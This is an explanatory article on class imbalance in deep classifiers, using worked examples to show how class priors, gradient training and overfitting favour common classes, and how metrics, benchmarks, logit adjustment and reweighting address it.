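# Class imbalance in deep classifiers: why common classes are favoured, and how logit adjustment and class-balanced losses correct it

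## Imbalanced data and how a classifier's errors are counted

A dataset is class-imbalanced when some categories have far more examples than others. Most uncurated data are imbalanced. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists everyday cases such as fraud among legitimate payments, rare diseases in medical records and defects on a production line, where the rare category is the one people most want to catch. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. When it learns from imbalanced data, it tends to do well on the common classes and badly on the rare ones. Two well-known corrections for deep classifiers (neural networks with many layers) are logit adjustment, which shifts the network's scores according to how common each class is, and class-balanced loss, which makes errors on rare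 classes count for more during training. Whether either helps depends on where the bias comes from and how many rare examples the network has to learn from.

Much of the research uses the word "long-tailed" instead of "imbalanced", and many authors treat the two as synonyms. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them. A long-tailed dataset usually has many classes, and its rare classes are small in absolute terms, sometimes with only a handful of examples each. In a dataset that is merely imbalanced, the rare classes can still have many examples. A dataset of ten million honest transactions and ten thousand fraudulent ones is imbalanced, for example, but ten thousand examples is plenty to learn from. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) adds that the rare classes of a long-tailed dataset matter a great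 deal taken together, even though each one is small.

### From an input to a predicted class

A deep classifier has two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, takes an input x (a photograph, say) and turns it into a list of numbers, the feature vector Φ(x). For images the extractor has often been a ResNet, a family of convolutional networks; a small member of the family, ResNet-18, produces 512 numbers per image. The smaller part is the last linear layer. It holds one weight vector w_y and one constant b_y for each class y, and from these it computes one score per class:

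f_y(x) = w_y · Φ(x) + b_y

This score is the logit of class y. The network predicts whichever class has the largest logit.

Logits can be any size and either sign. To read them as probabilities one applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum over all classes y′:

p_y(x) = e^{f_y(x)} / Σ_{y′} e^{f_{y′}(x)}

Suppose a network that sorts wildlife photographs gives one image the logits 2 for deer, 1 for fox and 0 for lynx. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged. Adding 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the lynx logit alone would multiply the odds of lynx against each other class by about ten and make lynx the prediction. Logit adjustment works by changing the differences between logits in this way.

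Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on each example. The standard one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, write it in two equivalent forms, and the second is the more useful here:

loss = −log p_y(x) = log [ 1 + Σ_{y′≠y} e^{f_{y′}(x) − f_y(x)} ]

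The loss is 0.41 if the photograph above shows a deer and 2.41 if it shows a lynx. The second form makes it clear that the loss falls towards zero, without reaching it, as the true class's logit rises above the others.

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of both parts, step by step, to lower the average loss over the training set. This amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation, so the softmax outputs can be treated as estimates of P(y | x), the probability of each class given the input. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, derives cross-entropy in this way. Every example has the same weight in the average, so a class with 5,000 images contributes 5,000 terms and a class with 50 images contributes 50.

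### Class priors and the imbalance ratio

The symbol n_y denotes the number of training examples of class y. The class prior π_y is that class's share of the training data, n_y divided by the total. Head classes have many training examples, and tail classes have few. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

Papers most often quote the imbalance ratio, but it leaves out how many examples the rare class has. Two popular image datasets both have a ratio of 100, but the smallest class has 50 images in one and 5 in the other. A network may well learn something general from 50 pictures of a truck, but it is much less likely to do so from 5.

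### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose we test the wildlife network on 1,000 new photographs, of which 900 show deer, 80 show foxes and 20 show lynx. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. The confusion table below compares the network's predictions with the truth. Each column is a true class, and each row is a label the network gave.

| Predicted | True deer | True fox | True lynx |
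|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 890 | 32 | 14 |
| Fox | 8 | 48 | 2 |
| Lynx | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The 942 correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so the network's accuracy is 94.2%. However, the lynx column shows that the network identified just 4 of the 20 lynx. The 16 it missed lower its accuracy by only 1.6 points. A rule that labels every photograph "deer" would be 90% accurate.

Recall, computed down a column, is the share of a class's members that the classifier finds. Here it is 98.9% for deer (890 of 900), 60% for foxes and 20% for lynx. Precision, computed along a row, is the share of a class's predictions that are right. It is 95.1% for deer, 82.8% for foxes and 66.7% for lynx (4 of 6). Recall matters to someone who wants to count every lynx in the forest, and precision to someone who must drive out to check each reported lynx.

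Balanced error averages the error rates of the classes and gives every class equal weight. With L classes it is

balanced error = (1/L) Σ_y P(prediction ≠ y | true class = y)

which is the same as one minus the average recall. For the table above it is 40.4%, a long way from the 5.8% that plain accuracy implies. The always-deer rule gets 66.7%, since it is perfect on one class and useless on two. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, offers a concrete reading of average recall, also known as macro recall. Pick a class at random, then pick a random member of that class, and average recall estimates the chance that the classifier gets it right. Random guessing scores 1/L however skewed the data are.

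A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over classes, which is 65.8% here. Some papers use the same name for the harmonic mean of precision and recall after each is averaged over the classes, which gives 68.9% on the same table. Opitz cites a proof that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

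The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a second network, B, predicts the rare animals more often. It correctly identifies 15 of the 20 lynx and 68 of the 80 foxes, but it mislabels 60 of the 900 deer, 36 as foxes and 24 as lynx. It also labels 3 foxes as lynx.

| Score | Network A (table above) | Network B | Always "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.2% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
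| Balanced error | 40.4% | 15.6% | 66.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 65.8% | 72.5% | 31.6% |
| Lynx recall | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| Lynx precision | 66.7% | 35.7% | undefined |

Network A has better accuracy, but B has a much better balanced error. In this test set, one missed lynx adds as much to balanced error as 45 missed deer, which reflects a judgement about what matters. If all mistakes matter equally and future photographs will contain the same mix of animals, accuracy is the right thing to maximise and A's preference for deer is sensible. Balanced error suits cases where every class should be recognised, however rare.

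Changing the mix of classes in the test set also changes precision and macro-F1, but not recall, and hence not balanced error. Opitz shows this by rescaling the columns of a confusion table, which alters how common each class is while keeping the classifier's error rates within each class fixed. Scaling B's table to 900 of each animal leaves its lynx recall at 75% but raises its lynx precision from 35.7% to about 92%, because correctly identified lynx now far outnumber other animals mistaken for lynx. Precision measured on a test set with equal classes is therefore a poor guide to precision in a forest where most animals are deer.

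### The standard test beds

Most of the evidence on deep classifiers comes from a few image datasets. The table gives their sizes as listed in *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The suffix LT stands for "long-tailed".

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 12,406 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
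| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 | 5 | 256 | 50 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 | 5 | 996 | 100 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 3 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images, each 32 pixels on a side, for each of ten classes such as dog and deer. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made long-tailed versions by discarding training images so that class sizes fall exponentially, with each class a fixed fraction of the size of the one before. They left the test set unchanged. When the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, that fraction is about 0.6, and the classes have 5,000, 2,997, 1,796, 1,077, 645, 387, 232, 139, 83 and 50 images. The same method gives versions with ratios of 10, 20 or 50, so researchers can vary the imbalance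 without changing the task. Cui and colleagues also applied it to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes and a tenth as many images in each.

ImageNet-LT and Places-LT come from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. They sampled from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, and from Places, a collection of scenes, following a Pareto distribution, the curve economists use for wealth that is concentrated in few hands. They then made the ImageNet-LT test set balanced on purpose. (Their paper puts Places-LT at 184,500 images, where later work uses 62,500.)

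iNaturalist is a dataset of plant and animal photographs that citizen scientists have identified. It is naturally imbalanced because some species are more abundant and easier to photograph than others (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017, *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*). That paper describes the 2017 version, which has over 5,000 species, but the 2018 version is the usual benchmark. Researchers evaluate classifiers on the 2018 version's 24,426 official validation images, three per species, although TensorFlow's catalogue also lists a separate test split of 149,394 images.

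Because these test sets hold the same number of images for every class, accuracy on them equals average recall, and the ordinary error rate equals the balanced error. Balanced error is therefore the natural score for the field, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-LT is one minus the balanced error. However, Zhu and colleagues also built a classification task from LVIS, a dataset of everyday objects, with between 1 and 9,156 test images per class. On data like this, the ordinary and balanced error rates differ.

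iNaturalist has only three test images per species, so recall for a single species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, which is too coarse to be very informative. Researchers therefore report averages over groups of classes. The usual boundaries, set by Liu and colleagues, are more than 100 training images for the head group, 20 to 100 for the medium group and fewer than 20 for the tail group. By that count, 3,224 of the 8,142 iNaturalist species and 136 of the 1,000 ImageNet-LT classes are tail classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, Zhu and colleagues instead define the tail by rank, as the four classes with the fewest training images. At an imbalance ratio of 100, two of those four have 232 and 139 images, which would put them in the head group of ImageNet-LT. Better tail accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT therefore doesn't show that a method helps classes with five training images.

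The datasets are old for the field but still used. *LIFT+* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100-LT, ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist 2018, with the same three groups.

### Three candidate causes

The literature offers three possible causes for a gap between head recall and tail recall. They can operate at once, and you cannot tell from the gap alone which are responsible. The first is the class frequencies themselves. A network that estimates P(y | x) correctly will resolve doubtful cases in favour of the common class, because that class is more likely in the data it learned from. The second is gradient training. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) found that the majority class dominates the early steps and that recall on the minority class drops before it recovers. The third is overfitting, the gap between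 performance on the training data and on new data. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) show that it is more severe for the minority class when a model has many dimensions and few examples to fit.

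## How class frequency shifts the decision boundary

The class frequencies are the easiest of the three causes to analyse, because their effect follows from Bayes' rule and doesn't depend on anything particular to neural networks. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class for a given input, P(y | x), in terms of the class prior π_y and P(x | y), which is how common inputs like x are within class y:

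P(y | x) = P(x | y) · π_y / P(x)

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare two of them. For a rare class r and a common class c, taking logarithms leaves

log [P(r | x) / P(c | x)] = log [P(x | r) / P(x | c)] + log (π_r / π_c)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of r against c, which is positive when r is the more probable class. The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical x is of r than of c. The second term contains only the priors, so it is the same for every input.

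In a softmax classifier, the difference between two logits, f_r(x) − f_c(x), estimates the log-odds of class r over class c given x. If the network estimated P(y | x) perfectly, this difference would include the log ratio of the two classes' priors. For the smallest and largest classes of CIFAR-10-LT, at an imbalance ratio of 100, that term is log(1/100), about −4.6. An image must therefore be more than 100 times as likely under the smallest class as under the largest before the smallest becomes the better guess.

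### Two Gaussians in the plane

To test their methods, Menon and colleagues used an artificial problem simple enough to solve by hand. Each input is a point in the plane, x = (x₁, x₂), and each class is a round Gaussian cloud, here with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The rare class is centred on (1, 1) and has 5% of the data, and the common class is centred on (−1, −1) and has 95%.

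A Gaussian's density falls off as e^{−d²/2}, where d is the distance from its centre. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore half the difference between the squared distances to the two centres, which simplifies to 2(x₁ + x₂). The prior odds are 19 to 1 against the rare class, so

log-odds of rare = 2(x₁ + x₂) − log 19 = 2(x₁ + x₂) − 2.94

Only the sum of the coordinates matters, so we can describe any point by its position t = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 along the line that joins the two centres. The rare class's centre is at t = +1.41 and the common class's is at t = −1.41. The log-odds of the rare class are 2.83t − 2.94. If the classes were equally common, the boundary would be at t = 0, midway between the centres. Including the priors moves it to t = 1.04, nearly three-quarters of the way from the midpoint to the rare class's centre.

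The error rates follow from the normal distribution. A rare point falls on the wrong side when a normal variable with mean 1.41 comes out below 1.04, which happens 35.5% of the time. A common point has to land above 1.04 from a mean of −1.41, which happens 0.7% of the time. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, give a general formula for the rare-class miss rate of two such Gaussians. If D is the distance between the centres and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the rate is

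Φ( −D/2 + (1/D) · log(π_c/π_r) )

With D = 2.83 and prior odds of 19, the error rate on the rare class is the same 35.5%. Without the prior term, it is 7.9%. The table shows these rates applied to 10,000 points, of which 500 are rare.

| | Boundary at 1.04 | Boundary at 0 | Always "common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare points missed (of 500) | 177 | 39 | 500 |
| Common points mislabelled (of 9,500) | 67 | 747 | 0 |
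| Overall error | 2.4% | 7.9% | 5.0% |
| Balanced error | 18.1% | 7.9% | 50.0% |

The midway boundary has a higher overall error than a rule that ignores the input, but its balanced error is by far the lowest of the three.

A rare-class point is about four times as likely as a common-class point to fall near t = 0.5. But common points outnumber rare ones by 19 to 1, so 82% of the points found there are common. Even at the centre of the rare class, a point has only a 74% probability of being rare.

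### Rarer classes and overlapping classes

The table below repeats the calculation for other class shares. The clouds stay fixed and only the prior changes. The last column is the fraction of the errors made by always predicting "common" that the optimal rule removes.

| Rare share | Accuracy-optimal boundary | Rare points missed | Overall error | Balanced error | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
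| 50% | 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 26.2% | 3.9% | 13.8% | 61% |
| 5% | 1.04 | 35.5% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 51% |
| 1% | 1.62 | 58.3% | 0.7% | 29.2% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 2.44 | 84.8% | 0.09% | 42.4% | 9% |

Once the rare share drops below about 1.8%, the boundary passes the centre of the rare class, and the most accurate rule misses more than half of its members. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, found the same decline for pairs of normal distributions. In one of their cases, the most accurate rule removes 80% of the trivial rule's errors when the classes are balanced, but only about half at 10 to 1 and a quarter at 50 to 1. They concluded that better learning algorithms can't solve the problem when the classes overlap, because no algorithm can beat the most accurate rule.

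As imbalance grows, the accuracy-optimal rule misses a larger share of rare-class examples, which raises its balanced error. The table shows that the lowest achievable overall error falls, although Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) state in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* that it rises. This error can never exceed the rare class's share of the data, because always predicting the common class gives an error equal to that share.

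The size of the effect depends on how much the classes overlap. If an input can only belong to one class, its likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, and no finite prior changes the prediction. Drummond and Holte compare the optimal rule with a baseline that always predicts the common class. For two overlapping uniform distributions, the optimal rule removes the same fraction of the baseline's errors however severe the imbalance, because part of each class lies where the other never occurs. For double-exponential distributions, which have fatter tails than the normal, it does no better than the baseline once the imbalance reaches about 8 to 1.

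Experiments with deep networks fit this pattern. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that imbalance did no harm when the class clusters were well separated. Otherwise, the harm grew with the imbalance ratio and the dataset's complexity.

### When the shifted boundary is a mistake

Cross-entropy training leads to the boundary at 1.04 because the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. If a fraction q of the points at some location are rare and the network gives the rare class probability p there, the average loss at that location is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives p = q. At t = 0.5, the best prediction is therefore 18% rare, even though the point looks more like a rare one. Alsulaimawi (2026) notes in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* that squared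 error has the same property, and losses with this property are called proper scoring rules.

This part of the bias is therefore correct when the goal is to predict the more probable class, given the mix of classes in the training data. It becomes a mistake when the goal is different, such as minimising balanced error, which in the example makes a missed rare point count as much as 19 mislabelled common ones. Real costs can have the same effect. Alsulaimawi's general rule is to predict the rare class when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the best boundary is back at 0. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan proved how to change the proportion of negative examples in a two-class training set so that an ordinary learner makes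 the best decisions under unequal costs.

The other case is a change in the class mix between training and use. If the two Gaussian classes became equally common after training, the network with its boundary at 1.04 would have an overall error of 18.1%, when 7.9% was achievable. Alsulaimawi describes a change in the opposite direction, where a diagnostic system learns from patients at a referral hospital, where the disease is relatively common. When doctors then use it in primary care, where the disease is much rarer, it raises too many false alarms. The likelihood ratio is the same in both places, so only the threshold has to change.

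Benchmarks with balanced test sets, such as ImageNet-LT, include this kind of change by design. Xia and Klusowski argue that practitioners who complain about imbalance are implicitly in the same position, because their data come from an imbalanced distribution and they want a classifier that does well on a balanced one.

### The premise behind the correction

All of this assumes that only the priors differ between training and use, while P(x | y) stays the same. This is usually called label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates it with a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from a year in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Because the detector still uses the old prior, it probably underestimates pneumonia in doubtful cases, and the true rate may well be above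 5%.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests that when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, it is reasonable to assume that P(x | y) stays fixed while class frequencies change. For example, an outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing what it looks like on an X-ray. The main alternative, covariate shift, assumes that P(y | x) stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes. That would be wrong here because, as Lipton and colleagues point out, a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times.

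The premise holds more or less by construction for CIFAR-10-LT, because the remaining training images and the test images come from the same collection. It can fail outside the benchmarks. If all the lynx photographs in a training set come from one camera in one valley, and the network is used across a whole country, P(x | lynx) has changed and adjusting the priors will not correct for that. The training data also need examples of every class that will occur in use, because the likelihood cannot be recovered for a class with a prior of zero.

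### A prior shift and a learning failure

When the boundary is in the wrong place only because of the priors, the network's log-odds are correct and the boundary is shifted by a known amount. Logit adjustment reverses this shift and recovers the lowest possible balanced error. In a learning failure, the network's estimate of P(y | x) is itself wrong or incomplete, so moving the boundary corrects only part of the error.

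Suppose a network in the Gaussian example has learned to use only the first coordinate, x₁. Along that axis the class centres are at +1 and −1, and the boundary that maximises accuracy is at x₁ = 1.47, so the network misses 68% of rare points. Moving the boundary to 0 cuts this to 15.9%, which is also the network's balanced error. That is still twice the 7.9% that a network using both coordinates could reach. Shifting the boundary further can't close the gap, because the missing information is in x₂.

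This network is nevertheless calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the points it gives a 30% chance of being rare, 30% are rare. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, observe that P(y | x) cannot be estimated exactly in practice and treat calibration as the weaker condition that a prior correction needs. In the example, calibration is enough to make the shift the right size, but it doesn't guarantee that the network makes full use of the input.

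Real networks don't seem to learn exactly the class prior of their training data. If a network estimated P(y | x) perfectly, its average predicted probabilities over the training set would equal the class priors. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) computed an average of this kind for a network trained on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200. It was higher than the class frequencies for head classes and lower for the others, so the network favoured head classes more than Bayes' rule would predict. They suggest overfitting as a possible reason.

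### What the priors cannot explain

The derivation does not use the number of examples. A rare class with 50 examples out of 1,000 and one with 50,000 out of a million both have a 5% share, so in both cases the boundary should move to 1.04 and the miss rate should be 35.5%. Similarly, CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100 have the same offset of −4.6 between their largest and smallest classes, although their smallest classes differ tenfold in size. If results on rare classes improve with more data while the class shares stay fixed, something other than the priors must be causing the improvement.

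Many experiments can't separate the effect of the class ratio from the effect of having few rare examples, because they change both together. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, for instance, found that recall on the rare class collapsed as they raised the imbalance in a genomic dataset, across models from logistic regression to boosted trees. But they held the ratio of total examples to features constant, so the rare class also shrank as the imbalance grew. In the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, too, a higher ratio always means smaller tail classes.

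*On the combined effect of class imbalance and concept complexity* (2021) trained fully connected networks on artificial data, varying the amount of data at each level of imbalance. With a small training set, the networks did poorly on imbalanced versions of even the two simplest tasks. With a larger one, they scored perfectly on those two tasks at every level of imbalance. A perfect score is possible only if the classes hardly overlap, and then the priors have almost no effect on the ideal boundary. The failures on the small training set must therefore have come mostly from the networks not learning that boundary.

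Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion theoretically. They also analyse two Gaussian classes with unequal priors, but in many dimensions, with the number of examples growing in proportion to the number of dimensions. Even when the boundary is moved to minimise balanced error, that error falls as the number of examples per dimension rises, with the class shares and the distance between the centres held fixed.

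## How gradient training favours common classes

The class priors determine where the ideal boundary lies, but not how training moves a network towards it. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, and the common classes dominate the first steps.

### The update to one class's weights

Consider the weight vector w_y that the last layer holds for class y. Differentiating cross-entropy over the whole training set gives this step:

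w_y ← w_y + (η/N) · [ Σ_{i in class y} (1 − p_y(x_i)) Φ(x_i) − Σ_{i not in class y} p_y(x_i) Φ(x_i) ]

Here N is the number of training examples and η is the learning rate. Each image of class y adds a multiple of its feature vector to w_y, which raises the class's logit for similar images. Each image of any other class subtracts a multiple of its feature vector, which lowers the logit. Zhu and colleagues call the first sum the reward and the second the penalty. Each multiple is the network's error on that image, so an image it already classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing.

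An untrained network gives each of the C classes a probability of roughly 1/C. If every image also has the same feature vector, the reward is proportional to n_y(1 − 1/C) and the penalty to (N − n_y)/C. The net signal is their difference, (C·n_y − N)/C, which is proportional to C·n_y − N. For CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, where C is 10 and N is 12,406, C·n_y − N is 37,594 for the largest class (5,000 images) and −11,906 for the smallest (50 images).

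| | Largest class (5,000 images) | Smallest class (50 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 4,500 | 45 |
| Penalty | 741 | 1,236 |
| Net signal | +3,759 | −1,191 |
| C·n_y − N | +37,594 | −11,906 |

The sign changes at the average class size, which is 1,241 images here. The first step therefore raises the scores of the three largest classes and lowers those of the other seven. The smallest class's own images supply less than 4% of the total push on its weights. On balanced data the formula gives zero for every class, so the network can learn only from differences between the images.

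Real feature vectors differ, and Zhu and colleagues present the formula as only one effect at the start of training. They also froze the weights of several networks and added up the rewards and penalties over one pass through the data. With ordinary cross-entropy on imbalanced datasets, the reward exceeded the penalty by a larger margin for head classes than for tail classes. On balanced datasets, the margin was similar across groups.

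### Learning the class frequencies first

The constant b_y follows the same rule with Φ(x) replaced by 1, so we no longer need to assume anything about the features. Its update is η times the difference between the class prior π_y and the average probability that the network gives class y, so b_y stops changing when the two are equal.

A network can therefore lower its loss quickly by outputting the class priors for every image, which means it always predicts the largest class. On CIFAR-10-LT, this reduces the average loss from 2.30 (the logarithm of 10) to 1.64. The loss falls to 0.91 on the largest class but rises to 5.51 on the smallest.

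Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks pass through an early stage in which they learn the best output that doesn't depend on the input. For squared error, this "optimal constant solution" is the average of the training labels, which in ordinary classification is the list of class priors. They proved that deep linear networks (stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity between them) learn this solution first if they have bias terms and the data meet a symmetry condition. These networks learn the patterns that link inputs to outputs one by one, strongest first. A bias term acts as an extra input that equals 1 for every example, which strengthens the constant pattern even when the bias itself starts at zero.

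Convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way, and removing their bias terms did not change this. The constant stage disappeared only when the researchers also moved each class's images to a separate region of a larger image, so that images of different classes had nothing in common. Ordinary images of different classes do share features, and the equal-features assumption exaggerates this overlap. The experiments used hierarchical labels, not a long tail of rare classes, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how much it harms rare classes.

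### The initial drop in rare-class recall

If the first steps raise the loss on a rare class, its recall should fall before it rises. Francazi and colleagues call this the minority initial drop. In one experiment they trained a small convolutional network to tell 30,000 CIFAR-10 images of animals from 500 images of vehicles. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), recall went to 100% on animals and 0% on vehicles.

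Their analysis splits the gradient into one part for each class. Let K be the length of the common class's gradient divided by the length of the rare class's gradient, and let α be the angle between them. A small step changes the rare class's loss by approximately

−η · (length of the rare class's gradient)² · (1 + K cos α)

The rare class's loss falls only if the last bracket is positive. At the start of training, K is roughly the imbalance ratio, because each class's gradient is a sum over its examples. With K = 60, the bracket is negative when the angle exceeds 91°, so even a slight conflict between the classes' gradients raises the rare class's loss. For the common class the corresponding ratio is 1/60, so its loss falls whatever the angle.

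Francazi and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings each class's gradient towards zero if the bracket stays positive at every step. They also used a simple quadratic loss to show that gradient descent cannot guarantee steady improvement for every class, even on convex problems, which have no poor local minima.

The drop ends when the common class's gradient has shrunk to about the size of the rare class's. They therefore expected the time needed to learn the rare class to grow in proportion to the imbalance ratio, and their figures roughly agree. The small network took 272 steps to reach an average test recall of 70% at a ratio of 7, and about 2,200 steps at a ratio of 60. But the two tasks used different images, so the comparison is loose.

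### Normalising each class's gradient

Dividing each class's gradient by its own length before adding them can prevent the drop, because it makes K equal to 1. If the steps are small enough, the loss of both classes then falls at every step unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and this requirement doesn't become stricter as the imbalance grows. On the animals and vehicles task, the normalised version took about 200 epochs to beat the best result that plain gradient descent reached in 3,500.

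In practice, though, almost everyone trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Normalising the gradients didn't remove the drop with SGD. At a ratio of 60, a batch of 128 images contains about two from the rare class, and the average gradient of two images points in a rather random direction. Normalising can't correct this because it changes only the gradient's length. Francazi and colleagues calculated that the share of a class's signal lost in this way is inversely proportional to the number of its examples in the batch.

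They tested this explanation by measuring the loss of signal during training and scaling up the rare class's gradient to compensate. This removed the drop, but the method is too slow for ordinary use. Oversampling, which repeats rare examples so that every batch contains equal numbers of each class, also removed the drop. The table gives the peak test recall in their runs, averaged over classes. The two long-tailed datasets have an imbalance ratio of 100.

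| Task | Full-batch | Full-batch, normalised | SGD | SGD, oversampled | SGD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 73.3% | 87.6% | 81% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 41.6% | 50.4% | 44.6% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 13.5% | 14.4% | 15.2% | 39.2% | 38.0% |

Normalising full-batch gradients hardly helped on CIFAR-100. Francazi and colleagues point out that neighbouring classes in CIFAR-100 have similar sizes, and that the dataset is hard mainly because its classes have so few images.

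### Which distinctions come first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10 each. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and separate common from rare digits by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183.

They reproduced this order in a simplified model that uses squared error and treats each example's feature vector as freely adjustable. In this model, rare classes take longer to learn by a factor of about the square root of the imbalance ratio, so about ten times as long at a ratio of 100. Francazi and colleagues expected a much stronger effect, with the delay growing in proportion to the ratio. The true rate is unclear because the models make different simplifications and neither set of experiments varies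 only the ratio.

*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* covers a wider range of data. It reports training curves for fully connected networks on 30 two-class datasets, mostly tables of numbers rather than images, with a maximum imbalance ratio above 110. Training accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three epochs. On the rare class, accuracy generally fell to 0% and loss rose before both recovered. The effect was slight on datasets with ratios below about 13.

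Two kinds of highly imbalanced dataset were exceptions. The first was a set of network-intrusion records with a ratio of 110, whose classes form well-separated clusters. The network learned both classes at the same pace. The other exceptions had many examples of the rare class. A protein dataset had a ratio of 111 but more than 1,290 rare examples, and its rare class improved more slowly than the common one without first dropping to zero. Two datasets with smaller ratios also suggest that the number of rare examples matters. The drop did not occur in a mammography dataset with a ratio of 42, but it did occur in a bacterial dataset with a ratio of 36, a similar degree of overlap and only seven rare examples.

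Directional noise is a plausible reason for the second kind of exception. The study used batches of between 1/32 and 1/100 of each dataset. A batch from the protein data would usually contain ten or more rare examples, but most batches from the bacterial data would contain none.

### Last-layer weight norms and the optimiser

Training can also make the norm, or length, of each w_y depend on how common class y is. The logit depends on the product of this norm and the length of the feature vector, so a class with a longer weight vector gets a higher score on any image whose feature vector points in roughly the same direction. *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation* (2026) gives the usual account, in which the total gradient that a class's weights receive over training is roughly proportional to the class's frequency. The norm of w_y and the constant b_y therefore both tend to grow with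 frequency.

The first-step formula alone does not predict this pattern. It gives a signal of zero for a class of average size and a large negative signal for the smallest class, so the smallest class would have a longer vector than the average-sized class. The link between norm and frequency must come from later steps, when the classes have distinct features and each example adds to its own class's vector in a consistent direction.

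The link between weight norms and class frequency also depends on the optimiser. Menon and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, five times with each optimiser. With SGD and momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), the norms closely followed class frequency. With Adam, they were either unrelated to frequency or larger for rare classes, although the balanced errors were similar. Dividing the weights by their norms, a popular remedy, therefore doesn't help a network trained with Adam.

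Menon and colleagues attribute the difference to the optimisers' implicit bias, the kind of solution each tends towards when many would fit the data, but they don't test this. *Long-Tailed Recognition on Binary Networks by Calibrating A Pre-trained Model* (2024), which also found large norms for tail classes under Adam, suggests a more specific reason. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If one weight has a typical gradient of 1 and another 0.01, SGD moves the first 100 times as far, but Adam moves both by about the same amount. Rare-class weights with small gradients therefore take relatively large steps.

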